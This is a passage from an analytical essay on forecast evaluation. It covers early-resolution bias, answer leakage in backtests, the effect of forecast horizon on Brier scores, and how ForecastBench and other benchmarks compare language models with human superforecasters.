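Some questions have the opposite asymmetry. The question "Will this company's chief executive still be in the job in ten years?" can resolve No next week, but it can resolve Yes only at the end of the ten years. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a true probability of 70%, and the departures are spread evenly over the decade. The first six questions to resolve will all resolve No. On those six, the accurate forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 10%, which is far too low, scores 0.01, as before.

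Mixing the two kinds of question doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the resolved set contains six by-date questions that resolved Yes early and six questions about chief executives that resolved No early. Half the answers are Yes, but the honest forecaster still scores 0.49 on all twelve and the reckless one 0.01, because something changed early in every case. An evaluator therefore can't detect the bias by checking only the share of questions that resolved Yes.

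Many questions can resolve either way before the deadline. A football club, for example, can secure the league title or drop out of contention with games still to play. For such questions, the direction of the bias depends on which answer tends to come sooner. Hoga and Lehmann sorted the questions in their data by hand, reading the resolution criteria of each. They found 197 that could be ruled out early but not confirmed early, and set aside another 235 because either answer could come early or because it was unclear when the question would count as resolved.

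An evaluator who only wants an unbiased score doesn't need this classification, because the cutoff rule depends on the last date on which any answer could arrive. Classifying questions is useful for testing whether forecasters treat the kinds of question differently, which Hoga and Lehmann wanted to know.

### Sorting by time to resolution

An analyst who groups questions by how long they took to resolve can reintroduce the bias, even after every deadline has passed. In the ten-year example, 15 questions resolved in the first five years, all Yes. The other 85 resolved later, 15 of them Yes and 70 No. The honest forecaster gave 30% for every question, and scores 0.49 on the quick group but about 0.16 on the slow one.

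Every question had the same ten-year horizon and the same forecast, so the analyst would be wrong to conclude that this forecaster is terrible at short-range questions and good at long-range ones. The quick group contains only events that came early. Because the slow group is missing those events, only 18% of its questions resolved Yes. When the groups are combined, the two distortions cancel and the score returns to 0.21.

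Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias", and it kept them from testing whether the distortion they were measuring grows as events become more distant. Their data recorded only when events happened, not when forecasters expected them to happen, so comparing quick events with slow ones would have made even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated in both groups. An analyst comparing short and long questions should sort them by horizon instead of by when the events happened.

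### Answers given away by having resolved

A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer, because a backtest only uses questions whose answers are known. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because No can't be confirmed until 2040. The same reasoning applies to questions that can only resolve early as No. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be No.

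Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published test sets for language models. Halawi and colleagues built a dataset in 2024 from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but did not remove those that might have stayed open, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, with questions that had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

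Suppose a model would normally score 0.20 on every question but gets the leaked ones exactly right. Its average improves to about 0.192 if 3.8% of the questions are leaked, and to 0.18 if 10% are. Either gain might change the order of two closely matched models. A model that doesn't exploit the leak scores worse on those questions instead. If it gives a reasonable 30% chance to an event with a distant deadline, and the question is in the test only because the event has already happened, it scores 0.49 on that question.

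Two equally skilled models can therefore get different scores because one reasons about how the test was built. But Paleka and colleagues have no proof that the leaks inflated any published claim, and they think rankings might still hold if all models exploit the leaks to a similar degree.

Hiding the test date from the model would make the leak harder to exploit, but the set would still contain too many early events. Training on the same questions would also reward the model for expecting things to happen soon. The cutoff rule removes both problems because a question whose deadline has passed could have resolved either way.

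The wording of questions can give away answers too. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to guess the answers from the text of the questions alone. They balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. The model answered 55% of Metaculus questions and 59% of Manifold questions correctly, but more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in a set that Dai and colleagues generated from news articles. Paleka and colleagues believe the model was finding shortcuts rather than forecasting. An evaluator could run a similar check on a new test set after applying the cutoff rule, because the rule doesn't address clues in the wording.

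### Why early rewards could inflate forecasts

Early resolution can distort the evaluation of forecasts, and Hoga and Lehmann argue that it can also change the forecasts themselves. Platforms usually reward forecasters as soon as a question resolves, and most people prefer earlier rewards. A by-date question gives an early reward only if the event happens, so an impatient forecaster has a reason to care more about being right when it does.

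They illustrate this with a best-of-three match between Alice and Bob. Alice has won the first game, so she can win the match in game two or game three, while Bob can win only in game three. A forecaster gives the probability that Alice wins the match and receives a reward based on the Brier score as soon as the match ends. Let p be the true probability that she wins it and P₂ the probability that she does so in game two. Let r be the extra value of an early reward, so that r = 0.1 means a reward after game two is worth 10% more than the same reward after game three. The forecaster's best report is

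G = (p + P₂ × r) / (1 + P₂ × r)

If each game is a coin toss, P₂ is 0.5 and p is 0.75. A patient forecaster, with r at zero, reports 75%. With r at 0.1, the best report is 0.80 / 1.05, or about 76%, and with r at 1 it is 1.25 / 1.5, or about 83%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the forecaster with r at 0.1 reports about 24%, below the true 25%, because the question can resolve early only if Bob loses.

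As r grows without limit, G approaches 100%, the same forecast that does best two years into the ten-year example. An extremely impatient forecaster ignores late rewards, just as a careless evaluator ignores late answers. Hoga and Lehmann connect this to the forecaster's dilemma. In both cases some outcomes count for more than others, so a proper score no longer rewards honest forecasts.

They also prove a version for forecasts of *when* something will happen, using a score that extends the Brier score to a range of dates. Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and equally likely at any time. The true probability that it happens in the first five years is 50%, but a forecaster who discounts rewards at a continuous rate of 10% a year would do best to report about 62%.

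### The evidence from Metaculus

To test whether real people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann compared the calibration of forecasts on 775 fixed-date events and 798 by-date events that could only happen early. The events came from Metaculus between its launch in 2015 and August 2024. The platform awards reputation points when a question resolves, so only by-date questions offer the chance of an early reward. If impatience affects forecasts, they should be too high only on the by-date questions.

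In the raw data, events that forecasters called 25% likely happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on by-date questions. But the two kinds of question also cover different topics. Elections account for about a quarter of fixed-date forecasts and under 3% of by-date ones, while technology and health are much more common among by-date forecasts. Forecasters also choose which questions to answer, so the two figures may reflect different people.

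To adjust for the difference in subjects, Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to give more weight to fixed-date questions on subjects typical of by-date questions, and vice versa. To adjust for the difference in forecasters, they fitted calibration lines for each of 202 people and averaged the results. For each kind of question, each person had made at least 80 forecasts covering at least 40 different events.

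The difference remained. For events that happen 30% of the time, the fitted lines imply an average stated probability of 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on by-date questions. For events that happen 70% of the time, the figures are about 70% and 79%. Using only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last, gave similar results. Miscalibration had a modest effect on accuracy, adding about 0.011 to the Brier score on by-date questions and 0.002 on fixed-date ones.

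This is good evidence that by-date forecasts on Metaculus were too high. It is weaker evidence that impatience was the reason. Rearranging the two-period formula gives

G / (1 − G) = p / (1 − p) × (1 + r × P₂ / p)

so impatience multiplies the odds of Yes by the amount in the last bracket, which is how much more a Yes reward is worth, on average, than a No reward. Going from 32.9% to 36.4% takes a factor of about 1.17. Going from 70% to 79% takes about 1.59, which means forecasters would have to value points for a Yes nearly 60% more than points for a No that mostly arrive a few months later.

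More likely events also tend to happen sooner, so the factor should increase somewhat with the probability, but this increase is steep, and the effect is very large for a short wait. The straight lines may exaggerate the increase, since at 90% they imply an impossible average by-date forecast of 100.4%. Still, under the formula, the overstatement should shrink towards zero for near-certain events, but in the fitted lines it keeps growing. That growth would be easier to explain if forecasters also underestimated how often things that look certain get delayed.

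Hoga and Lehmann accept that their data can't distinguish impatience from a cognitive bias closely tied to by-date questions. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, reports that forecasters on both Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions, tended to overestimate the chance that questions would resolve positively. A general lean towards Yes could make by-date forecasts too high even if nobody was thinking about rewards, but it would also raise forecasts on fixed-date questions, where the 202 forecasters were about right.

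Hoga and Lehmann's main argument against a cognitive bias uses the 197 events that could only be ruled out early. Impatient forecasters should give these events probabilities that are too low, and on average they did, although the pattern was less clear. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive bias would change direction when the question is reversed. Most of the events were competitions such as the Super Bowl, and there were too few for the full analysis.

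This is evidence against a general lean towards Yes, but much weaker evidence against a tendency to expect change too soon, which would produce the same reversal as impatience. For example, someone who expects a chief executive to leave sooner than she will gives too high a probability to "Will she leave by 2030?" and too low a probability to "Will she still be in charge in 2030?".

Hoga and Lehmann suggest a controlled experiment as a next step. One design would give two random groups the same by-date questions, rewarding one group as soon as each question resolves and the other only at the deadline. If impatience causes the overstatement, the second group's forecasts should be lower. If both groups overstate by the same amount, the cause is probably how people think about change.

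Someone who uses these forecasts might want to correct them before the cause is settled, for example by reading a 79% forecast on a by-date Metaculus question as roughly 70%. Hoga and Lehmann list such corrections among the possible remedies but note that they require knowing exactly how people misreport. They don't expect the effect to be the same size in other settings. They expect a larger effect for long-range forecasts, where the wait for a No is longer, but couldn't test this because most of Metaculus' long-range questions had not yet reached their deadlines and so failed the cutoff rule.

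Two of their other remedies are hard to put into practice. A platform could make late rewards larger to make up for the wait, but it would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. It could stop rewarding forecasters altogether, but that would remove the incentive for careful work, and forecasters would still care about their reputations.

Hoga and Lehmann prefer to turn by-date questions into fixed-date ones. A platform would ask whether China will have invaded Taiwan by 1 January of a given year, rather than when it will invade, and would wait until that day to reward forecasters, even if the invasion happens long before. An evaluator who follows the cutoff rule already waits until the deadline to compute the score, so the platform could give out rewards on the same day. The platform still can't control informal rewards. A commentator who publicly predicts a war gets credit on the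 day it starts, while one who predicts no war within ten years has to wait all ten.

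## Measuring how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon

Comparing a forecaster's average scores at different horizons can make accuracy appear to improve as the horizon lengthens, even when every question is harder to forecast from further ahead. This happens because the near and far forecasts are about different questions.

### Three ways to compare near and far

Suppose a platform has 100 short questions and 100 long ones. The short questions are evenly balanced, like close elections, and forecasters answer them one month ahead with an average Brier score of 0.20. Only 7% of the long questions resolve Yes. Forecasters score 0.06 on these 24 months ahead, and 0.03 when they answer them again one month ahead.

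| Comparison | Near or short | Far or long | Apparent effect of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across all forecasts | 0.115 at one month | 0.06 at 24 months | Accuracy improves |
| Between questions | 0.20 on short questions | 0.045 on long questions | Accuracy improves |
| Within the same questions | 0.03 at one month | 0.06 at 24 months | Accuracy gets worse |

The comparison across all forecasts sets the average for one-month forecasts against the average for 24-month forecasts. Half of the one-month forecasts are about short questions, while all of the 24-month forecasts are about long ones. The result therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the platform has. With 300 short questions instead of 100, the one-month average would be about 0.16, even though nobody's forecasts had changed.

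The comparison between questions averages the scores of each question's forecasts, then compares questions that stay open for a long time with those that resolve quickly. This helps show which questions are easy, but the long ones here are easy because one outcome is much more likely than the other. Only the comparison within questions keeps the subject and the answer fixed while the forecast horizon changes.

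Forecasts should improve as the date approaches, because a calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a Brier score of p × (1 − p), and new information reduces this on average. The comparison is useful for measuring how much they improve. The same forecasters should answer at both distances, since otherwise the early scores may be worse only because less skilled people answered first. The result applies only to the kinds of question that were open at both distances, which in the example excludes close elections, because nobody has tried to forecast one 24 months ahead.

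### Counting back from the deadline

Analysts often measure the forecast horizon back from the day a question resolved, because that is the date in the data. For by-date questions, this can reverse the trend in accuracy. Take the hundred ten-year questions from the previous section, each with a 30% chance of Yes and with the events spread evenly over the decade. Suppose the honest forecaster keeps every forecast up to date, lowering it as time passes without the event, and the analyst waits until all the deadlines have passed.

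| Distance measured from | Score nine years before | Score one year before |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| The day the question resolved | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The first row covers all 100 questions at both distances. If an event has already happened, the forecaster knows the answer and scores zero on it. In the second row, the one-year figure includes 27 events that are about to happen. The forecaster can't foresee them and gives them probabilities between 4% and 30%, for an average score of 0.67. The nine-year figure covers almost only questions that will resolve No. The forecaster therefore appears to be twice as accurate at nine years as at one, but actually gets much more accurate as the deadline approaches.

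Comparing forecasts within questions doesn't fix this by itself. On each question that resolves Yes, the forecaster's score gets worse until the day of the event, because they are right to lower the probability while nothing happens. To measure the horizon's effect, an analyst should count back from the deadline and keep already settled questions in the set.

### What the records of human forecasters show

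The pseudonymous writer niplav made all three comparisons in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, using resolved yes-or-no questions from two public sites. The PredictionBook data were about 44,000 individual forecasts on 13,356 questions. The Metaculus data were about 48,000 successive values of the community's combined forecast on 557 questions. On both sites, the median horizon was about four months, and fewer than a quarter of the forecasts had horizons longer than a year.

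| Comparison | Metaculus: change in Brier score | PredictionBook: change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Across all forecasts | 0.005 worse per extra year | 0.003 better per extra year |
| Between questions | 0.002 better per extra year, well within chance | 0.008 better per extra year |
| Within questions | 0.003 worse per extra day | 0.002 worse per extra day |

The first two rows show almost no relationship, with correlations between -0.05 and 0.05. In the comparison across all forecasts, the usual significance test gives p-values below 0.0001 for both sites, but it assumes that every forecast is independent. Eighty successive values of one community forecast are all scored against the same answer, so the Metaculus sample is much closer to 557 observations than to 48,000. Resampling whole questions instead of single forecasts would give a more realistic margin of error.

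The within-question slopes have the expected direction but are impossibly steep. Extended in a straight line, they would reach a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, after about ten months on Metaculus and thirteen on PredictionBook. This is probably because they average the slopes of short and long questions. If the score on a one-week question goes from 0.25 to 0.05, it changes by 0.029 a day. The same improvement on a two-year question is a change of 0.0003 a day. The average of the two, about 0.014, describes neither question. Questions with few forecasts add to the problem, and niplav had to drop PredictionBook questions with fewer than ten forecasts, leaving 849, to get a sensible figure.

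A better approach is to subtract each question's average score and average horizon from the scores and horizons of its forecasts, then fit a single line to all the forecasts. A reader of niplav's analysis tried a version that subtracted only the average scores, and found that forecasts made further ahead did slightly worse on both sites. Leaving the horizons unadjusted makes the slope too shallow, so the true effect is probably larger.

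niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, which the analysis defines as a Brier score of 0.24. One type of curve put that point at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another put it at 75 days and less than one day. Both fitted the data about equally badly, and niplav warns against taking the numbers too seriously. Both curves also assume that scores rise towards 0.25 with distance. On lopsided questions they needn't, because someone who knows only that 12% of such events happen can score 0.106 at any distance.

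Long-range questions may be easier in some cases. niplav gives the example of a double pendulum, which is hard to predict one second after release but easy to predict an hour later, when it will be hanging straight down. People may also ask long-range questions mostly about things that change slowly, such as population. But niplav counted back from the day of resolution and kept only resolved questions, so long-range questions could also appear easier because of early-resolution bias or because of counting from the wrong date. PredictionBook records the planned resolution date as well as the date when somebody judged the question, so an analyst could repeat the work using the planned date.

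*Range and Forecasting Accuracy* cites a 2021 study by Charles Dillon that found the same pattern. Dillon analyzed 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by 1,846 people and calculated the score each group of forecasts would have earned if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

| Time before resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Score expected if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
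| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The last column hardly changes. Nearly all of the improvement at long range comes from people giving more extreme probabilities, mostly low ones, which score better when they are roughly right. Experience doesn't seem to explain it, since the mix of frequent and occasional forecasters was similar in every band. But 76 people made 68% of the forecasts, so the long-range rows may depend heavily on which questions a few people chose.

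Dillon also found that the further ahead people looked, the more they overestimated how often things would happen. A fitted correction turns a 50% forecast into about 32% for forecasts more than five years ahead, compared with about 45% for those under a year ahead. This may be partly because Dillon again measured the horizon back from resolution, which leaves events that happened early out of the long-range group. Leaving out unresolved questions has the opposite effect, since many of them will eventually resolve No. Without the questions' deadlines, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

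In Dillon's Metaculus data, accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, as expected. Across 798 questions, the community's forecasts scored 0.151 at horizons under a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two longer bands (lower is better). The community was somewhat underconfident in every band, unlike the individual forecasters on PredictionBook.

### A flat line with very few long questions

A later edition of Metaculus' track record, with 1,710 resolved questions, scores two combined forecasts at fixed forecast horizons. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, while the Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and makes the result more extreme.

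| Time before resolution | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| Six months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| One year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Three years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| Five years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 |

The table doesn't support the conclusion that the Metaculus Prediction's accuracy holds steady for three years, or that it collapses after that, though someone who read only the Metaculus Prediction column might conclude both.

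Each row includes only the questions that were open that long, so accuracy on the same questions could change a lot with the horizon even though the row averages barely differ. Suppose the 334 questions in the one-year row scored 0.07 a month before they resolved. The other 1,129 questions in the one-month row would then have averaged about 0.117. On the 334 longer questions, the Metaculus Prediction's score would have been 0.07 at one month and a much worse 0.111 at one year. Metaculus could show whether this happened by publishing the one-month score for those 334 questions.

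The apparent collapse is based on eight questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed in the first section, the margin of error is about ±0.05 for 57 independent questions and ±0.14 for eight. One confident mistake could account for the entire rise. A forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, and if one of the eight questions had that score, the other seven would average only 0.09. Long questions are also less independent than short ones, because a single surprise such as a pandemic can make many forecasts wrong at once.

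The gap between the two columns is more informative because both forecasts cover the same questions in each row. It widens from 0.006 at one month to 0.034 at one year. The weighting may matter more when the outcome is further away, or it may help more on the kinds of question that stay open for a long time. Comparing the two forecasts on a fixed set of long questions would show which explanation is right.

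The AI questions in the same record are too few to show any trend. The Community Prediction's score worsens from 0.205 on 40 questions at one month to 0.254 on 13 at one year, while the Metaculus Prediction's improves from 0.142 to 0.107 on the same questions. Only one question remains at three years. The Metaculus Prediction was about 8 percentage points from the right answer, for a score of 0.007, and the Community Prediction was about 54 points away, for a score of 0.292.

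Metaculus analyzed a broader set of 64 yes-or-no AI questions and found scores of 0.207 for the community and 0.182 for its own prediction, averaged over the time each question was open. It objected to the claim that the community was doing little better than chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would, on average, score worse than 0.207 on any question whose probability is between 30% and 70%. In simulations that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Since luck can affect an average over 64 questions that much, 13 questions are too few to establish how the average changes with the forecast horizon.

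All of these figures measure the horizon back from resolution and include only resolved questions, so they have the same weakness as the earlier data. The cutoff rule excluded most of the long-range questions in Hoga and Lehmann's Metaculus data, so a corrected version of this table would probably have even fewer questions in its bottom rows.

### Why skill can fall while the score holds steady

The base rate also changes with distance. In the Metaculus data, questions that stayed open longer resolved Yes less often, which makes a low Brier score easier to achieve. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to separate this effect from what the forecaster contributes, and researchers still use it, for example to evaluate groups of AI agents in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). It splits the Brier score into three parts:

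Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, an analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between how often each group's events happened and the base rate of the whole set. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Base-rate uncertainty is o × (1 − o), where o is the base rate, and it is the same for every forecaster who answers those questions.

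Suppose a forecaster gives 50 questions an 80% chance of resolving Yes, and 35 of them do. The forecaster gives another 50 a 20% chance, and 15 of them resolve Yes. The observed frequencies are 70% and 30%, so each group's forecast is off by 10 points and the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each frequency is 20 points from the base rate of 50%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

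Two forecasts can have the same score for very different reasons:

| | One month ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Forecasts, all well calibrated | 80% on half, 20% on half | 20% on everything |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skill over the base rate | 36% | 0% |

Skill is the forecaster's proportional improvement over always stating the base rate, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the base-rate uncertainty. At two years, this forecaster can't tell likely events from unlikely ones at all. The Brier score stays at 0.16 because the two-year questions have more lopsided base rates, which lowers the score enough to offset the lost knowledge.

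In the example at the start of this section, forecasters scored 0.06 on the long questions from 24 months away. Saying 7% every time would have scored 0.065, so their skill was only about 8%, even though 0.06 looks far better than the 0.20 on the short questions. One month ahead, their skill was 54% on the long questions and 20% on the short ones.

The Metaculus Prediction's score of 0.104 at three years raises the same issue. If 12% of those 57 questions resolved Yes, someone who always said 12% would have done about as well. If 35% did, the Metaculus Prediction's score was less than half that of someone who always said 35%. On PredictionBook, the expected score falls with distance either because the base rate falls or because people discriminate better, and only better discrimination would be a reason to rely on long-range forecasts. Publishing the share of Yes answers in each row would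 settle both cases.

The split is unreliable for small samples. If eight forecasts all state different probabilities, each group contains one question, so the event frequency in each group is either 0% or 100%. The formula then always gives perfect discrimination, whoever made the forecasts. The base rate is also an awkward benchmark with so few questions, because it is calculated from their outcomes and no forecaster could have known it in advance. A base rate from similar earlier questions is a fairer comparison.

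### Evidence from language models

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests language models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions in nine subject areas, drawn from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions. It compares each model with a constant forecast equal to the base rate, the overall share of Yes answers, to see whether reading the question helped at all. It compares two models only on questions that both answered. Grouping the same questions by horizon, with a separate base rate for each group, would show whether the models' advantage over the base rate shrinks at longer horizons.

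Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects questions from the prediction market Kalshi, measures the effect of the forecast horizon directly, though over short spans. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated models on 1,367 of its events that had resolved by 11 October 2025. The models forecast each event repeatedly, each time halfway between the previous forecast and the close, so a first forecast 16 days ahead would be followed by others at 8, 4, 2 and 1 days. At each step, all the models received the same news and the current market prices.

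The models' and the market price's scores generally improved as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market when the event was further off, but the market did better near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining broad knowledge when there is little evidence, while traders react faster to breaking news. They exclude forecasts from the last three hours from their main results because those forecasts mostly test who has the latest information.

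Yang and colleagues' comparison across distances pools different events, since an event first forecast two days ahead can't contribute to the one-week average. An event like the basketball championship, with 30 teams and one winner, would add many questions at long range that are easy to answer No, while a single match adds an even contest. Yang and colleagues recognise that raw scores at different distances mix skill with difficulty, and use the market price as a moving baseline. Because the market and the models forecast the same events at each distance, changes in their ranking are better evidence than the slope of either line.

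This pattern may still not show that the models have better information than traders at long range, because the models had access to the market price. Yang and colleagues also found that the models usually gave more cautious probabilities than the market, and this caution alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the early price is 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. Moving it to 75% improves the expected Brier score from 0.22 to about 0.21 without any information about the event. If the late price is 98% for events that happen 98% of the time, moving it to 90% worsens the expected score from 0.020 to 0.026. Comparing the models' forecasts with market prices moved towards 50% by a simple formula would show whether the models contribute anything more.

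Early-resolution bias is probably small here because about 76% of the events were in sport, where most dates are fixed, and because an event counted as resolved only when all its separate questions had answers. But the large share of sport also makes the results a poor guide to a five-year policy question, since matches become more predictable in their last hours for reasons that have little to do with why a housing law succeeds or fails.

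A fixed model also gets out of date, which is easy to confuse with the effect of the horizon. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which models' accuracy on questions about the news declined over time, even when the models could retrieve recent articles. A model whose training ended in January is more out of date when it forecasts a December event than a March one, even if it makes both forecasts one week ahead. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to vary the horizon while holding the time since training ended constant.

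The effect of the forecast horizon can also depend on how the evaluator asks the question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested models in simulated worlds, with yes-or-no questions and matching questions about quantities. It scored the quantity forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models. On the matching quantity questions, the correlation turned negative at long horizons, reaching −0.42.

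When the study turned the models' quantity forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold, the more capable models came out ahead again, so the format of the answers doesn't explain the reversal. The study traces the loss to the upper tail, the probabilities the models gave to very high values. Suppose two models agree on the chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, but one also gives a large chance to more than a million. They would get the same score on a question about 1,000 cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to a health ministry ordering vaccines. The results come mainly from simulations, so the size of the effect in real forecasting is uncertain, but an evaluator studying long horizons should still test several thresholds.

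Language-model results at horizons beyond a year are harder to interpret. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used one- and two-year forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They gave a model the experts' recent forecasts and the actual figures for the past three quarters, and asked it to combine the experts' latest forecasts into one. The experts had already done the long-range forecasting, so this tests whether the model can judge which of them to trust. The instructions also name the date being forecast, so the model may remember the answer if that date falls before the end of its training data. ForecastBench avoids this problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but its first three-year forecasts won't resolve until 2027.

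## Comparing forecasters who were scored on different kinds of question

In 2026 ForecastBench compared current language models with people who had made their forecasts in July 2024. The two groups had answered different questions, so the comparison relied on an estimate of how each would have done on the other's questions. Such an estimate is less reliable if some forecasters are better at particular kinds of question.

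### When a ranking survives a change of questions

The simplest model of a forecaster's score on a question is

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

Lower Brier scores are better, so a skilled forecaster has a low forecaster effect and a hard question has a high question effect. The noise is luck, which averages out over many questions. If A's forecaster effect is 0.03 lower than B's and both answer the same questions, the question effects cancel and A's average score is about 0.03 lower, whether the questions are about elections, share prices or both. If this model were right, a ranking based on one-month questions would also hold for ten-year questions.

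The model assumes that nobody has a speciality. Statisticians relax this by adding an *interaction*, a term that depends on both the forecaster and the kind of question:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + interaction + noise

With an interaction, the average Brier scores might look like this:

| | Data-series questions | One-off events |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.12 |
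| Leader | A, by 0.03 | B, by 0.04 |

Without the interaction, B would score 0.19 on one-off events, which is 0.03 worse than A, the same gap as on data-series questions. With the interaction, the ranking depends on the mix of questions. If w is the share of data-series questions, A's average minus B's is 0.04 − 0.07w, so A leads when w is above about 57%. On a resolved set that is 80% data series, A has the better average, 0.144 against B's 0.160. But B is the better choice for a user whose questions are 80% one-off events, because B would average 0.130 on them and A 0.156.

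Even with an interaction, the ranking stays the same for any mix of questions if the same forecaster leads on every kind of target question. For example, if B scored 0.17 on one-off events, A would lead by 0.03 on one kind of question and 0.01 on the other, and so would lead on every mixture. Checking whether one forecaster leads on every kind requires a separate average for each, with enough questions in each to tell who is ahead.

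ForecastBench has had a reversal like the one in the table. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's o3 was the best language model on data-series questions and its GPT-4.5 the best on market questions. GPT-4.5 led on market questions because it had the market price in its instructions and mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. That lead is therefore not a reason to choose GPT-4.5 for forecasting one-off events that no market covers.

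### Subtracting the difficulty

When two forecasters have answered different questions, the question effects no longer cancel. ForecastBench estimates these effects and subtracts them, using a different method for each kind of question.

For data-series questions it uses *two-way fixed effects*, which gives each forecaster and each question a number, chosen so that the two add up as closely as possible to the actual scores. This method can compare forecasters who share no questions, as long as other forecasters link them. Suppose a group of people scored 0.10 on questions from 2024, where an old model scored 0.14. On questions from 2026, the old model scores 0.18 and a new model 0.15. Because the people beat the old model by 0.04, the method estimates that they would have scored 0.14 on the 2026 questions, just ahead of the new model.

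That assumes the people's lead over the old model would still be 0.04 two years later, but by then the old model's knowledge is out of date. If this accounts for 0.02 of its 0.18, the 2026 questions are easier than they look, and the estimate for the people should be 0.12. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark, ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. People and newer models may then have to be compared through a chain of other models, and each link has its own error. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the human experts, and Bastani and colleagues describe their relative performance as fully extrapolated through other models.

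For market questions, the benchmark measures difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, and subtracts it from each forecaster's score. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36, or −0.13 after the adjustment, and one who said 20% scores 0.64, or +0.15. Anyone who submits that day's price gets zero on every question. The method needs no chain of shared questions, but it assumes that the difference between a forecaster's score and the market's is unrelated to the size of the market's error.

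Dominus checked this on about 423,000 resolved forecasts and found that it doesn't hold on average. When the market's squared error was 0.30 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.20 higher, so forecasters with harder questions got better adjusted scores. This advantage doesn't necessarily reflect insight. Someone who always forecasts 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every question, and so beats the market by the most on the questions where the market's error is largest.

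ForecastBench's developers tested the adjustment in simulations where they knew each forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is a strong case for adjusting, though we can't learn from simulations how much real forecasters specialise.

Both methods also require resolved questions, because the market's squared error is unknown until a question resolves and the fixed effects are estimated from scores. The housing adviser has no difficulty estimate for her questions about 2031, and no set of similar five-year questions to borrow one from. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell her which forecaster to choose, because it would subtract the same number from everybody's score on a question. She would need evidence about the interaction between forecaster and kind of question, which requires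 scores on questions like hers.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Thirty-nine of them answered ForecastBench's questions in July 2024, and the benchmark has used their median forecast as its human standard since then. In October 2025 they led GPT-4.5, the best model then on the leaderboard, by 0.081 to 0.101 in adjusted Brier score. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match them in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

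On 14 April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected to claims that models had already caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, pointed out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mainly data-series questions and those with the shortest horizons. The claims of parity relied on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only data-series questions. Four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still was by mid-April.

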